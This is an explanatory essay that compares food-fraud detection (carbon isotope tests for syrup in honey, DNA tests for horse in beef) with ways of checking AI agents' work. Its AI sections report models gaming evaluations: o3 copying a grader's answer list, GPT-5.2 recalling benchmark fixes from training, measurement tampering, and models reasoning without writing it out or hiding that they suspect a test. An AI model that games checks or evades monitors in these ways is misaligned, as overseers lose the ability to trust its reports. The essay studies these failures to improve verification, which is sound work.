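The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions, which are public, in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a setting with a specific name, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google also reproduced fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Hiding a test during the work is not enough if the model saw the answer beforehand. The Decoder pointed out that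 OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that made its rivals look good, but the worked examples are specific enough for outsiders to check.

Fixes that pass the tests can also be poor. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, to judge AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. The fixes also came from agents of 2024 and 2025. Still, the benchmark failed some correct fixes and passed others that maintainers did not want.

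### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, that is, add it to the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on lesser matters such as readability.

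The checks go well beyond ordinary tests:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.
- Limits on which files and how many lines the agent may change discourage needless rewriting.
- A language model adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names, so a good fix does not fail for calling a function something unexpected.
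- Another language model reviews style and design against written criteria.

The maintainers also tested their own grading. Each wrote a deliberately bad solution and tried to get it accepted, then wrote a good but unusual one to see whether it would be rejected. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They call an accepted wrong solution a false positive, which is the opposite of how food testing uses the term.

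Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and 43% more of the criteria that can block a merge. It also puts more weight on requirements that a competent programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a user reports a fault and similar code elsewhere has the same fault, the agent should fix both. At launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%, so the gap between the two models grew from 7.1 to 19.2 percentage points.

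Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, which makes outside checking harder. Epoch AI's page *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info." Merging also may not be the right standard. An AI agent auditing the new tasks found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted. Maintainers' approval is a closer proxy for good software than a test score, but maintainers miss things too.

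### Closer proxies, more proxies or the thing itself

Someone who finds a measure too easy to fake can replace it with one closer to the goal. Dye binding does this for protein, and tests of combined features do it for software. Each check then takes more effort, and the change helps only if the new measure is harder to fake. The most detailed measure isn't always the closest to the goal. For example, the test that required the name "get_annotation" checked a precise detail that didn't matter.

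Another option is to use several proxies, so that a cheat has to fake them all. A dairy could check the freezing point of milk as well as its nitrogen, because added water brings the freezing point closer to that of pure water. By a rough calculation, the 2.3 g of melamine in the earlier example would undo only about a fifth of that change. About 2 g of table salt would undo the rest, however, so two cheap additives could defeat both tests. Proxies work best together when faking one makes another worse. Visible and held-out tests make a good pair because a compiler that stores the answers to the visible tests gains nothing on the held-out ones.

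Using many proxies also produces more false positives if good work has to pass every one. If each of ten checks wrongly failed 3% of good work, independently of the others, about 26% of good work would fail at least one. FrontierCode's maintainers spent much of their 40 hours per task keeping such errors down. At that rate, the 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours.

The last option is to measure the property itself. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran alone, but the programs were meant to speed up the training of a whole AI model, which the researchers could also measure. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster alone but did not speed up training. Training a model takes far longer than timing a small program, so a developer might use the quick measure during the work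 and the slow one before accepting the result.

The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a study by the software company 1Password of AI-written repairs to complex security flaws. Only 26.0% of the repairs fully removed the flaw without materially changing what the program did. A later review of the study found that 86% blocked the attack supplied with the task. The reviewers had other complaints, including that some agents were told to apply the wrong fix, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. But blocking one attack is much easier than removing the weakness behind it, and a buyer who saw only the 86% figure would probably expect too much.

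Sometimes the property that matters can only be observed too late to be a useful check. Infant formula is meant to nourish babies, and the first evidence that Sanlu's formula failed to do so was its effect on the babies who drank it. Parents complained to the company in December 2007. Sanlu detected melamine in June 2008 and told the local government in August, but the provincial government did not learn of it until 9 September.

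### Goals with no separate measure

Automated tools are good at finding crashes because a crash looks much the same in any program. Logic bugs are harder to find because, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), they break implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop that lets a customer use the same voucher twice may run without any error. Someone has to realise that there is a rule and write it down before a test can check it.

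For other goals, the rule is hard to write down even for someone who knows the work well. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the change, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. No test of the program's current behavior could reveal this problem, so until someone changes the function, the maintainer's opinion is the best evidence available. Checking such work therefore requires the judges described in the previous section, despite their weaknesses.

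Some goals concern how a result is produced. "Organic" describes how a farmer grew a carrot, and an organic carrot may contain exactly the same substances as an ordinary one. Similarly, a user may want an AI agent to work out an answer instead of copying it, but the two answers can match word for word. In such cases, measuring the result more accurately won't help, so the checker has to find out how it was produced.

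## Looking for traces that only the genuine process leaves

Honey carries a trace of where its sugar came from, unlike an organic carrot, which may carry no trace of how the farmer grew it. Maize and clover take carbon from the air in different ways, so their sugars can differ very slightly in weight even when they are chemically identical. Laboratories have used this difference to look for cheap syrup in honey since the late 1970s, and for a time the test worked well.

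### Light and heavy carbon

Almost all carbon atoms are carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons. About one in 90 is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron. Both forms are stable, so the proportion of each in honey doesn't change during storage. They take part in the same chemical reactions, but carbon-13 is heavier and reacts slightly more slowly.

Most plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called rubisco, which takes up the lighter form of carbon more readily. Botanists call them C3 plants because the first compound they make from it has three carbon atoms. C3 plants make up about 90% of plants, including rice, wheat and sugar beet, according to *Methods for verifying honey authenticity*, an EU web page from the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality. Bees collect most of their nectar from C3 plants.

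Maize and sugar cane are C4 plants. They capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme less selective than rubisco, then concentrate it around rubisco, which uses nearly all of it, both heavy and light. Their sugar therefore contains more carbon-13.

Chemists express the proportion as a delta value, δ13C. If R is the ratio of carbon-13 atoms to carbon-12 atoms, then:

δ13C = 1000 × (R of the sample − R of the standard) / R of the standard

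The standard is an internationally agreed reference material, and the unit is parts per thousand (‰). Plants contain less carbon-13 than the standard, so their values are negative. At −25‰, the ratio is 2.5% lower than the standard's. Elflein and Raezke (2008), in *Improved detection of honey adulteration*, give these typical values:

| Material | δ13C (‰) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in air | −7 to −9 |
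| High-fructose maize syrup | −9.5 to −9.8 |
| Cane sugar | −10.3 to −12.2 |
| Genuine honey (451 samples) | −23.0 to −27.3 |
| Beet sugar | −24.3 to −26.4 |
| Rice syrup | −26.1 to −27.4 |

Honey typically has about 1,090 carbon-13 atoms for every 100,000 carbon-12 atoms, and maize syrup has only about 18 more. To measure this difference, a technician burns 0.2 mg or less of honey, and a mass spectrometer sorts the resulting carbon dioxide by weight. Elflein and Raezke measured every sample three times and accepted the result only if the values were within 0.2‰ of one another.

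### Why the test uses the honey's own protein

The original test measured only the honey as a whole, and natural variation limited what it could detect. A honey that started at −27.3‰ could be mixed with 20% maize syrup and still measure about −23.8‰, a normal value for honey. Cheats could therefore add up to about 20% syrup without much risk of being caught.

In 1989 the chemists White and Winters reduced this to about 7% by comparing the honey with its own protein. The protein and the sugar normally come from much the same plants, so their carbon is similar. In the 451 genuine honeys, the protein averaged −25.2‰ and the whole honey −25.5‰. Syrup contains hardly any protein, so adding it changes the honey's value but not the protein's. Chemists call this built-in reference an internal standard. With it, the laboratory can estimate the value a particular honey should have without knowing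 which flowers the bees visited.

AOAC International, which publishes official methods of analysis, adopted the test in 1998 as method 998.12. AOAC International's *C-4 Plant Sugars in Honey* (2023) is the current entry. The formula is:

apparent C4 sugar (%) = 100 × (δ protein − δ honey) / (δ protein + 9.7)

The 9.7 comes from maize syrup, which has a value of about −9.7‰. The denominator is the distance between pure honey and pure maize syrup, and the numerator is how far this honey has moved towards the syrup. Laboratories fail a honey when the result exceeds 7%.

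Suppose that a honey's protein and sugar both start at −25.0‰. The results for different syrups would be:

| What the cheat adds | δ honey (‰) | Apparent C4 sugar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −25.00 | 0% | Pass |
| 20% maize syrup (−9.7‰) | −21.94 | 20% | Fail |
| 20% mixed C3 and C4 syrup (−19.8‰) | −23.96 | 6.8% | Pass |
| 20% rice syrup (−26‰) | −25.20 | −1.3%, reported as 0% | Pass |

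For maize syrup, the numerator is −25.0 + 21.94 = −3.06 and the denominator is −25.0 + 9.7 = −15.3, which gives exactly 20%. Rice syrup shifts the honey's value slightly in the opposite direction, so the test can still read zero when a fifth of the jar is syrup. Elflein and Raezke added 20% of the mixed syrup, which is a real product, to acacia honey. The test read only 5.5%, and they estimated that it would miss this syrup below about 27%.

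Even maize syrup can give a misleading figure, because protein and sugar don't match perfectly. Rogers, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Modification of AOAC Official Method 998.12 to Add Filtration and/or Centrifugation*, sent five honeys to ten laboratories. One was an American clover honey with 15% added maize syrup, but the test showed only about 11%. Before the syrup was added, the honey measured roughly −3%, which hid some of the syrup. By the formula, a cheat could add about 9% maize syrup to that honey before reaching the limit.

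### Comparing the sugars with one another

Elflein and Raezke's improved test separates the sugars before measuring them. It uses liquid chromatography, in which water carries the diluted honey through a column packed with a material that holds back some sugars longer than others. As each group of sugars leaves the column, the instrument converts it to carbon dioxide and measures its carbon. This gives separate values for fructose, glucose, two-unit sugars and three-unit sugars, which the laboratory compares with one another and with the value for the protein.

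In genuine honey these values are close together, since the sugars all came from nectar. From their 451 honeys, which came from 25 countries, Elflein and Raezke derived three limits:

- Fructose and glucose may differ by at most 1.0‰.
- No two of the measured values may differ by more than 2.1‰.
- The protein may lie at most 1.0‰ below the whole honey.

The first two limits are about three times the typical spread (the standard deviation) among genuine honeys. A European Commission laboratory that later used the test widened the limits to 1.33‰ for the fructose and glucose pair and to around 2.5–2.7‰ for the other pairs, to allow for measurement error.

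The test can catch syrup that leaves the average almost unchanged. One acacia honey passed the older test with a reading of 3.9%, but its fructose was at −23.8‰ and its glucose at −26.0‰, which is too far apart for sugars from the same nectar. The two-unit sugars can also reveal syrup, because honey contains so little of them that even a small amount of syrup can supply a large share. In another honey that passed the older test, these sugars were at −17.3‰, while the honey as a whole was at −23.8‰.

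Elflein and Raezke applied both tests to 684 honeys that already looked suspicious. The older test flagged 3% of them and the new one 34%. Nobody knew how many were really adulterated, so we can't tell from these figures how often the new test is right. For one sample, they reproduced the suspicious pattern by adding about 11% rice syrup to a genuine honey. India's food regulator, FSSAI, now includes the new test among the official methods in its *Manual of Honey and Other bee Hive Products* (2024).

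### Genuine honey that fails

Both versions of the test depend partly on the protein, which is a poor guide for mānuka, an expensive honey from New Zealand. The five honeys that Rogers and colleagues sent out included two supposedly genuine mānuka honeys that had failed the official test before. Both failed again in the trial, with average readings of about 9%.

One suspected cause of the false positives was pollen, which the usual preparation can extract along with the protein. The laboratories repeated the test after filtering the honey, and again after both filtering and centrifuging it. Neither mānuka honey passed after filtering alone. After both steps, the mānuka honeys averaged about 7.5% across the laboratories, but the clover honey with added corn syrup fell from 11% to about 7%. Leaving out a few outlying measurements changes these figures somewhat, but either way, the extra steps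 brought the adulterated honey's result closer to those of the genuine honeys.

The main cause now seems to be methylglyoxal, a compound that mānuka honey contains in unusually large amounts. The British government's *Review of methods applied in the 'From the Hives' survey* (Defra, 2025) concluded that a process in such honeys can lower the carbon-13 in the protein. *C4 sugar adulteration methodology* (Grainger, 2022) notes that honey with more than 250 mg of methylglyoxal per kilogram often fails. Buyers seek out mānuka for its methylglyoxal, so the honeys they value most may be the most likely to fail.

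The improved test has the same weakness. The reviewers saw no sign of genuine mānuka among the 451 reference honeys, and New Zealand is not listed as a country of origin. Elflein and Raezke had also screened their reference honeys with several established tests, including the older isotope test. Such screening is a sensible way to exclude adulterated honey, but it tends to exclude unusual genuine honey too.

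### When the syrups changed

Elflein and Raezke wrote in 2008 that adulteration with maize and cane syrup had fallen to a low level, while adulteration with beet and rice syrup was increasing. In a 2021–22 European survey of imported honey, the older test was no longer effective at finding suspicious samples. Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues (2023) conclude in *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* that cheats had switched mostly to rice, wheat and beet syrups.

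Rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60 per kilogram, while imported honey averaged €2.32. Replacing a fifth of the honey with syrup would save about 36 cents per kilogram, or roughly €7,000 on a 20-tonne shipment. The cheat doesn't need special chemistry to imitate the carbon in honey, because rice plants make sugar with similar carbon.

The older test is still useful, because if laboratories abandoned it, cheats could safely use maize and cane syrup again. The improved test is harder to pass, because a syrup has to match honey in each of its sugars and not just on average. But the Knowledge Centre for Food Fraud and Quality warns that suppliers now sell syrups whose carbon matches that of honey, and no carbon isotope test can detect those.

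The carbon test was always weak because the trace it measures comes from the plant, not from the bees that turn nectar into honey, and rice leaves much the same trace as clover. The test worked for a while only because the cheapest syrups happened to come from maize and cane, whose trace is different. Similarly, a long log, a detailed plan and a folder of test files usually accompany real AI work, but a language model can write all of them without doing the work. A better trace would be one that an agent could produce only by achieving its goal.

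### Machine-checked proofs

Some solutions contain the evidence that they are correct. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them together, and fake factors cannot pass. A mathematical proof is similar if a computer can check every step.

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core verifies that every step follows from earlier ones and from the accepted axioms. Who wrote the proof and how persuasive it sounds don't affect the result. A false statement has no valid proof, and anyone who has the files can rerun the check. To fake a proof, an agent would therefore have to find a fault in Lean itself or change what the theorem means.

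On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Faisal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026) that an internal version of Claude found the results, and that AI models wrote Lean proofs of 132 main theorems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that is faster than any earlier method at solving a problem underlying two US standards.

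However, it is faster only when the keys are far larger than those in use. At ordinary sizes it would take vastly more computation than existing attacks. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, therefore states that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The proofs establish that the theorems are true, but a bank that wants to know whether its messages are safe also has to check what the theorems imply for keys of the size it uses.

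On his blog, in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo makes the related point that a correct formal proof doesn't make the Lean statement equivalent to every claim in the published paper. The computer may have checked something different from what somebody wanted to know.

Such a gap could matter for ordinary work. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

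Some shortcuts are easy to look for. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and authors can add their own axioms, so a checker can search for both. Other shortcuts take more work to find. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The post argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-written code first needs further tests, which in many cases nobody has yet run systematically. One reason for caution is that Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject every invalid proof.

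How much a reader has to check depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The final statement of Anthropic's AI-generated Lean proof expresses this in a few lines, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares the proof's intermediate results with the papers they came from. Some were narrower than the originals and others used different definitions, but none of the differences revealed an error. The differences also don't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the final statement matches the theorem.

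They matter more to someone who wants the written argument checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that an AI can change a proof's meaning while translating it into Lean and still produce something Lean accepts. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This is a problem for anyone relying on the written version, but a valid Lean proof of the right statement still proves the theorem.

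Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, but a mathematician can often tell whether one short statement means what it should. A notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, warns that people still need to verify that the statements match the original papers.

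Someone using a proof checker still has to judge the statement and its definitions, but not the proof itself, which may have a thousand steps. This helps a great deal in mathematics and with some software. It helps little with a request such as "make this report clearer", because nobody can write that as a formal statement.

### Repeating the result

Even when a goal has no formal statement, someone else may be able to repeat the work. If an agent claims that a new method makes a program 30% faster, a second party can run the old and new versions on another computer. This would probably reveal an invented figure or a result that depended on one lucky run.

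The honey trial shows that repeating a test helps rule out laboratory error but not a flaw in the test itself. Rogers and colleagues divided each honey into coded portions, so that no laboratory knew what it was testing or which portions were duplicates. By the formula, 37 of the 40 readings for the two mānuka honeys were above 7%. The ten laboratories agreed closely, generally to within 0.2‰ for whole honey and 0.3‰ for protein under the official method, so a careless technician or a faulty instrument is unlikely to explain the mānuka results. If the honeys were genuine, ten competent laboratories independently reached the wrong verdict because they all relied on the protein.

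AI benchmarks can go wrong in the same way. GPT-5.2 had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified during training. Anyone who reran the benchmark would presumably have got a similar score and might have concluded that the score was sound. A tester who repeats a benchmark should change whatever the original result might wrongly depend on, for instance by writing new problems or measuring the same ability in another way.

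People can also use a second AI to repeat a check. Asher had one AI agent compare the Lean code with the mathematical papers and another challenge its findings, which led to some corrections. This is encouraging, but it is only one person's account of one project. Two copies of the same model probably share many blind spots, much as the laboratories shared an assumption, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between people or systems that work differently.

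### Agreement between separate measurements

The improved honey test works because several traces in honey come from the same nectar and so should agree. The difference between fructose and glucose can still expose a cheat who gets the average right.

Real success at a task often has several effects too. If an agent makes a website faster, pages should load sooner, the servers should have less work to do and fewer visitors should give up waiting. An agent that merely alters the timer changes only the measured load time. The researcher peralice caught Fable 5.2 through a mismatch of this kind, between its explanations and its code.

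The obvious countermove is to fake every measurement. AI safety researchers call this measurement tampering, and Fabien Roger and colleagues studied it in 2023. They built four text datasets in which every measurement indicated success, sometimes only because of tampering, and tried to distinguish the real successes from the tampering. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement. The models they used are now very old, so the work is useful mainly as an early statement of the problem.

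Tampering is easiest when all the measurements pass through one place. If the agent can edit the database that stores the loading times, the server records and the visitor counts, it can make them agree, so checking all three is little better than checking one. It would be better to take at least one measurement from a system the agent cannot reach, such as a separate computer that loads the page every few minutes.

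Disagreement can also have an innocent cause. In the improved honey test, one instrument measures the protein and another the individual sugars. The experts who advised Defra warn that if laboratories don't calibrate both instruments to the same standard, hidden biases can affect the differences between their results. Similarly, an honest agent may report a faster time than its user gets because they ran the program on different machines. Before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating, the user should check that the two measurements are comparable.

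### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can record a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it produces text. Other kinds of work have no close equivalent to this source of evidence. The hope is that activations can serve as a kind of internal standard, because what a model writes about its work may be misleading and the activations behind that writing may show something different.

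Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, explains why this has become more urgent. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes out the reasoning that matters. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

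One approach is to translate a model's activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. They are scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

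The backup was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which is only a proxy for faithful descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training, but a description can read well and still be partly wrong.

A more direct approach is to train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise a particular pattern in the activations. The AI company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that its probes can detect it efficiently enough for large-scale use. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of work, so it has an interest in the result. The earlier detector that Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing when nobody had planned the deception. Newer probes may well be better, but they need testing on the kind of misconduct that actually occurs.

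Even a perfect probe for cheating would not show whether a task had succeeded. Most of the failures in SpecBench were not deliberate exploits, and an agent that has made an honest mistake may show no internal sign of reward hacking. Probes are most useful alongside a check of the result, where they can help explain why work failed or whether to trust work that passed.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute similarly says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

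Checking a model's activations also requires access to them. A food inspector can buy a jar of honey and send it to any laboratory, but customers of the leading AI companies usually receive only a model's output. The developer keeps the activations and has a commercial interest in what they show, so customers have to trust its account unless an outside auditor can examine them too.

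## Testing for known substitutes

In November 2012, Ireland's food safety authority began testing beef products for horse. This was a targeted test, which looks for a specific substitute or cheat. Targeted tests can be extremely sensitive, and a positive result identifies the substitute. But they find only what someone has thought to look for, and in 2012 few European laboratories were looking for horse.

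### Horse in beef burgers

The authority used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). A technician extracts DNA from the food and uses enzymes to copy chosen stretches many times. If the stretches are specific to horses, even a tiny amount of horse DNA produces enough copies to detect. The Irish survey tested for cattle, pigs and horses, so it would not have detected goat.

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland found horse DNA in ten of 27 burger products (37%), none of which had horse on the label (FSAI, 2013). Food Law News' *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013) reports that 23 of the 27 contained pig DNA, and that nine of the ten products with horse DNA had only very low levels of it. In the tenth, a Tesco burger, horse made up about 29% of the meat. The authority also tested 31 beef meals, such as lasagne and cottage pie, and 19 salamis. None contained horse DNA,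 but 21 of the beef meals contained pig DNA (The Irish Times, *Horse DNA found in third of burger products surveyed*).

The low levels at first suggested an accident. In *Straight from the horse's mouth* (Carolan, 2013), Alan Reilly, the authority's chief executive, said that nobody would profit from adding less than 1% horse, so his staff suspected accidental contamination at factories that processed several species. They bought more samples, repeated the tests and sent some samples to a second laboratory in Germany. On 11 January 2013 the laboratories reported the 29% figure, which was much harder to explain as an accident. A test that showed only whether horse was present would have given the same result for all ten burgers.

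Reilly says there was no tip-off. His staff had imagined how a dishonest processor would cheat, and chose products in which other flavours would disguise the meat. Prices gave them another reason to test. *Food safety and authenticity in the processed meat supply chain* (2013), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains that beef had become much more expensive without a matching rise in shop prices, while horsemeat had become cheaper. Reilly put horsemeat at €700 to €900 a tonne and beef at €3,500 to €4,000. At those prices, replacing 29% of the beef would save roughly €750 to €950 per tonne of meat.

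Luck helped too. According to the Irish Examiner's *Horsemeat tests ‘were not part of conspiracy’*, Reilly told British MPs that finding the 29% burger was "like winning the Lotto".

### Why earlier checks missed the horse

Irish officials inspected Silvercrest, the factory at the centre of the case, every month. In a statement published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2013), the agriculture minister said his department had carried out 7,189 inspections of meat plants in 2011, against a target of 3,055. It also tested up to 30,000 food samples a year for microbes and chemicals, because the main purpose of the testing was safety. Officials checked labels and documents as well, but EU law did not require DNA tests and food producers did not generally use them.

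British authorities had last tested for horse in 2003, when they found no significant problem, but they did test for other species. In 2012, one in six of 833 samples contained meat from a species that should not have been there, up from one in ten in the previous two years. The National Audit Office counts this among the signs of heightened risk that the authorities missed. A test for pig can't detect horse, but the rise might have prompted someone to test for more species. The Irish authority estimated that the adulteration had been going on since at least April 2012.

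Once investigators knew what to look for, they found horse within 11 days in frozen trimmings labelled as Polish beef, even though Silvercrest produced about 200 million burgers a year and the suspect batches contained ingredients from some 40 suppliers. Five of nine samples were clearly positive, with between 3.8% and 37.8% horse.

Tests soon spread across Europe. By the end of August, British food businesses had tested 24,480 samples and found horse in 47, or about 0.2%. That is far below the Irish 37%, but the Irish survey counted traces and had chosen products suited to fraud. The whole trade also knew that laboratories were looking for horse when most of the British tests were done.

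### Syrup markers in European honey

Horse DNA in a beef burger has an obvious source. Syrup in honey is harder to identify because both consist mainly of the same sugars, so laboratories look for by-products of syrup manufacture. A marker is a substance whose presence points to a particular substitute.

The European Commission's laboratory used several markers in its 2021–22 survey of imported honey, known as "From the Hives". Officials in 15 EU countries, Switzerland and Norway took random samples from 320 consignments, mostly at border posts. The honey came from 20 countries. Ždiniaková and colleagues flagged 147 consignments (46%) as suspicious. A survey in 2015–17 had flagged only 14%, but with less sensitive methods, so the increase doesn't show that fraud had become more common.

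Besides the carbon isotope test on individual sugars, the laboratory used four kinds of marker:

- **Long sugar chains.** Manufacturers make syrup from rice or wheat by using enzymes to cut starch, a long chain of glucose units, into simple sugars. If they don't cut it completely or purify the syrup thoroughly, some fragments remain. The laboratory looked for chains of 6 to 9 units with one instrument and 10 to 19 with another.
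- **Mannose.** This simple sugar can form during the production of high-fructose syrup. The laboratory confirmed each finding with a second instrument.
- **AFGP**, short for 2-acetylfuran-3-glucopyranoside. This compound occurs in rice syrup, in amounts that depend on the raw material and the manufacturing process.
- **Difructose anhydrides.** These compounds form when fructose is heated enough to caramelise, which can happen while a manufacturer makes syrup.

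The laboratory flagged a honey if it contained any one of these markers or failed an isotope test. This rule makes sense because syrups differ in their by-products, and a supplier who removes one marker may leave another. But it also gives genuine honey several ways to fail. Only 44% of the flagged consignments contained two or more marker substances. If the laboratory had required two markers, it would have flagged about 65 consignments, or 20% of the total.

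The laboratory recorded whether each marker was present but not its amount, so it could not estimate how much syrup any honey contained. Its methods were also outside its accreditation, formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. Ždiniaková and colleagues warn that a national authority may have to retest a honey before taking legal action.

### What the British experts questioned

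Ždiniaková and colleagues counted ten British consignments, all of them suspicious, though shipping records suggested that the honey might have come from other countries and only been processed in Britain. The British government asked independent experts to review the methods. Their report, which Defra published in February 2025, counts 13 British samples, and neither report explains the difference.

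Although the government had an obvious interest in clearing British honey, the experts did not clear the samples. They give their reasons for each marker and conclude that the strength of the evidence varied between samples.

| Test | Possible explanation other than added syrup | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| Long sugar chains | They occur naturally at unknown levels, and more may survive in honey taken early from the hive | Give less weight |
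| Mannose | Linden and chestnut honeys contain it, and it can come from insects or yeast | Give little weight, and don't prioritise a honey on this alone |
| AFGP | No known natural source in honey, but bee feed or trace contamination can introduce it | Among the most important tests |
| Difructose anhydrides | Heating honey while drying it may produce them | Keep the test, but its weight is unclear |
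| Carbon isotopes | Natural variation, especially in mānuka | Among the most important tests |

Sugar chains and mannose were the markers that flagged honeys most often in the survey, and the experts trusted these two least. Ždiniaková and colleagues don't report how many honeys failed on those markers alone, so readers can't work out how many would still be suspicious under the experts' weighting.

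Drying honey may affect two markers at once. Bees normally reduce the water in nectar inside the hive, while their enzymes break down the longer sugar chains. In humid climates, and for much of China's honey, people remove the water by machine instead. If they take the honey early, the enzymes have less time to work and more chains may survive. A hot evaporator could also produce difructose anhydrides. Of the 89 consignments from China, 66 were suspicious. These effects might explain some of those 66, although added syrup would leave the same markers.

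The experts suggest ways to tell the two apart. Chains from syrup may show a regular series of lengths, which natural chains tend not to have. Heating honey also raises its level of another compound, hydroxymethylfurfural (HMF). If a honey contains difructose anhydrides but little HMF, the heating may have happened earlier, when someone made the syrup. The experts say laboratories need a database of syrups and honeys to find out whether such patterns are reliable.

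Bee feed is another innocent source of syrup. Beekeepers often have to feed their colonies, and some members of the group thought that feed could persist in a hive for up to eight weeks. No published evidence supports that figure. They considered honey with less than 5–10% syrup unlikely to have been adulterated for profit. At the prices in the survey, adding 5% syrup would save only about nine cents per kilogram. The laboratory did not measure how much syrup the honeys contained, so nobody can tell how many of the 147 fell below the 5–10% range.

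Even measuring a marker might not show how much syrup is present. A given level of AFGP could come from a little syrup that is rich in it or a lot of syrup that contains hardly any. The experts also wanted the limits of detection, the smallest amounts that the tests can reliably detect, but the survey report omitted them for mannose, AFGP and difructose anhydrides. Without those limits, a positive result might reflect only traces, like those of horse in nine of the Irish burgers.

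The experts objected to the word "suspicious" and preferred "flag for further investigation". By their reasoning, 46% of consignments needed another look, and the share that contained added syrup could be well below that. The share with added syrup could also be higher, because a well-purified syrup might contain none of the markers and also match honey's carbon isotope ratio.

### Rules for catching known cheats

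The nearest AI equivalent of a marker is a trace that a known form of cheating leaves in the record of an agent's work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a benchmark in which software logged every command an agent ran and every file it read or changed. Software then used fixed rules to search the log for six kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the grading or skipping required steps. Across 13 models, the share of runs with at least one exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

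Such rules can catch cheating that a check of the result would miss. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 had to extract certain entries from a large file. It found the grader's list of answers and copied it. The submission was correct, so the copying was visible only in the log.

Thaman checked the rules by reviewing 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false positives, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used what it found. None of the unflagged runs contained cheating, but a sample of 50 is small enough that up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain it, which would nearly double the average exploit rate of 6.5%. Thaman calls the reported rates lower bounds because new kinds of cheating may not trigger any of the rules.

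### Three detectors compared

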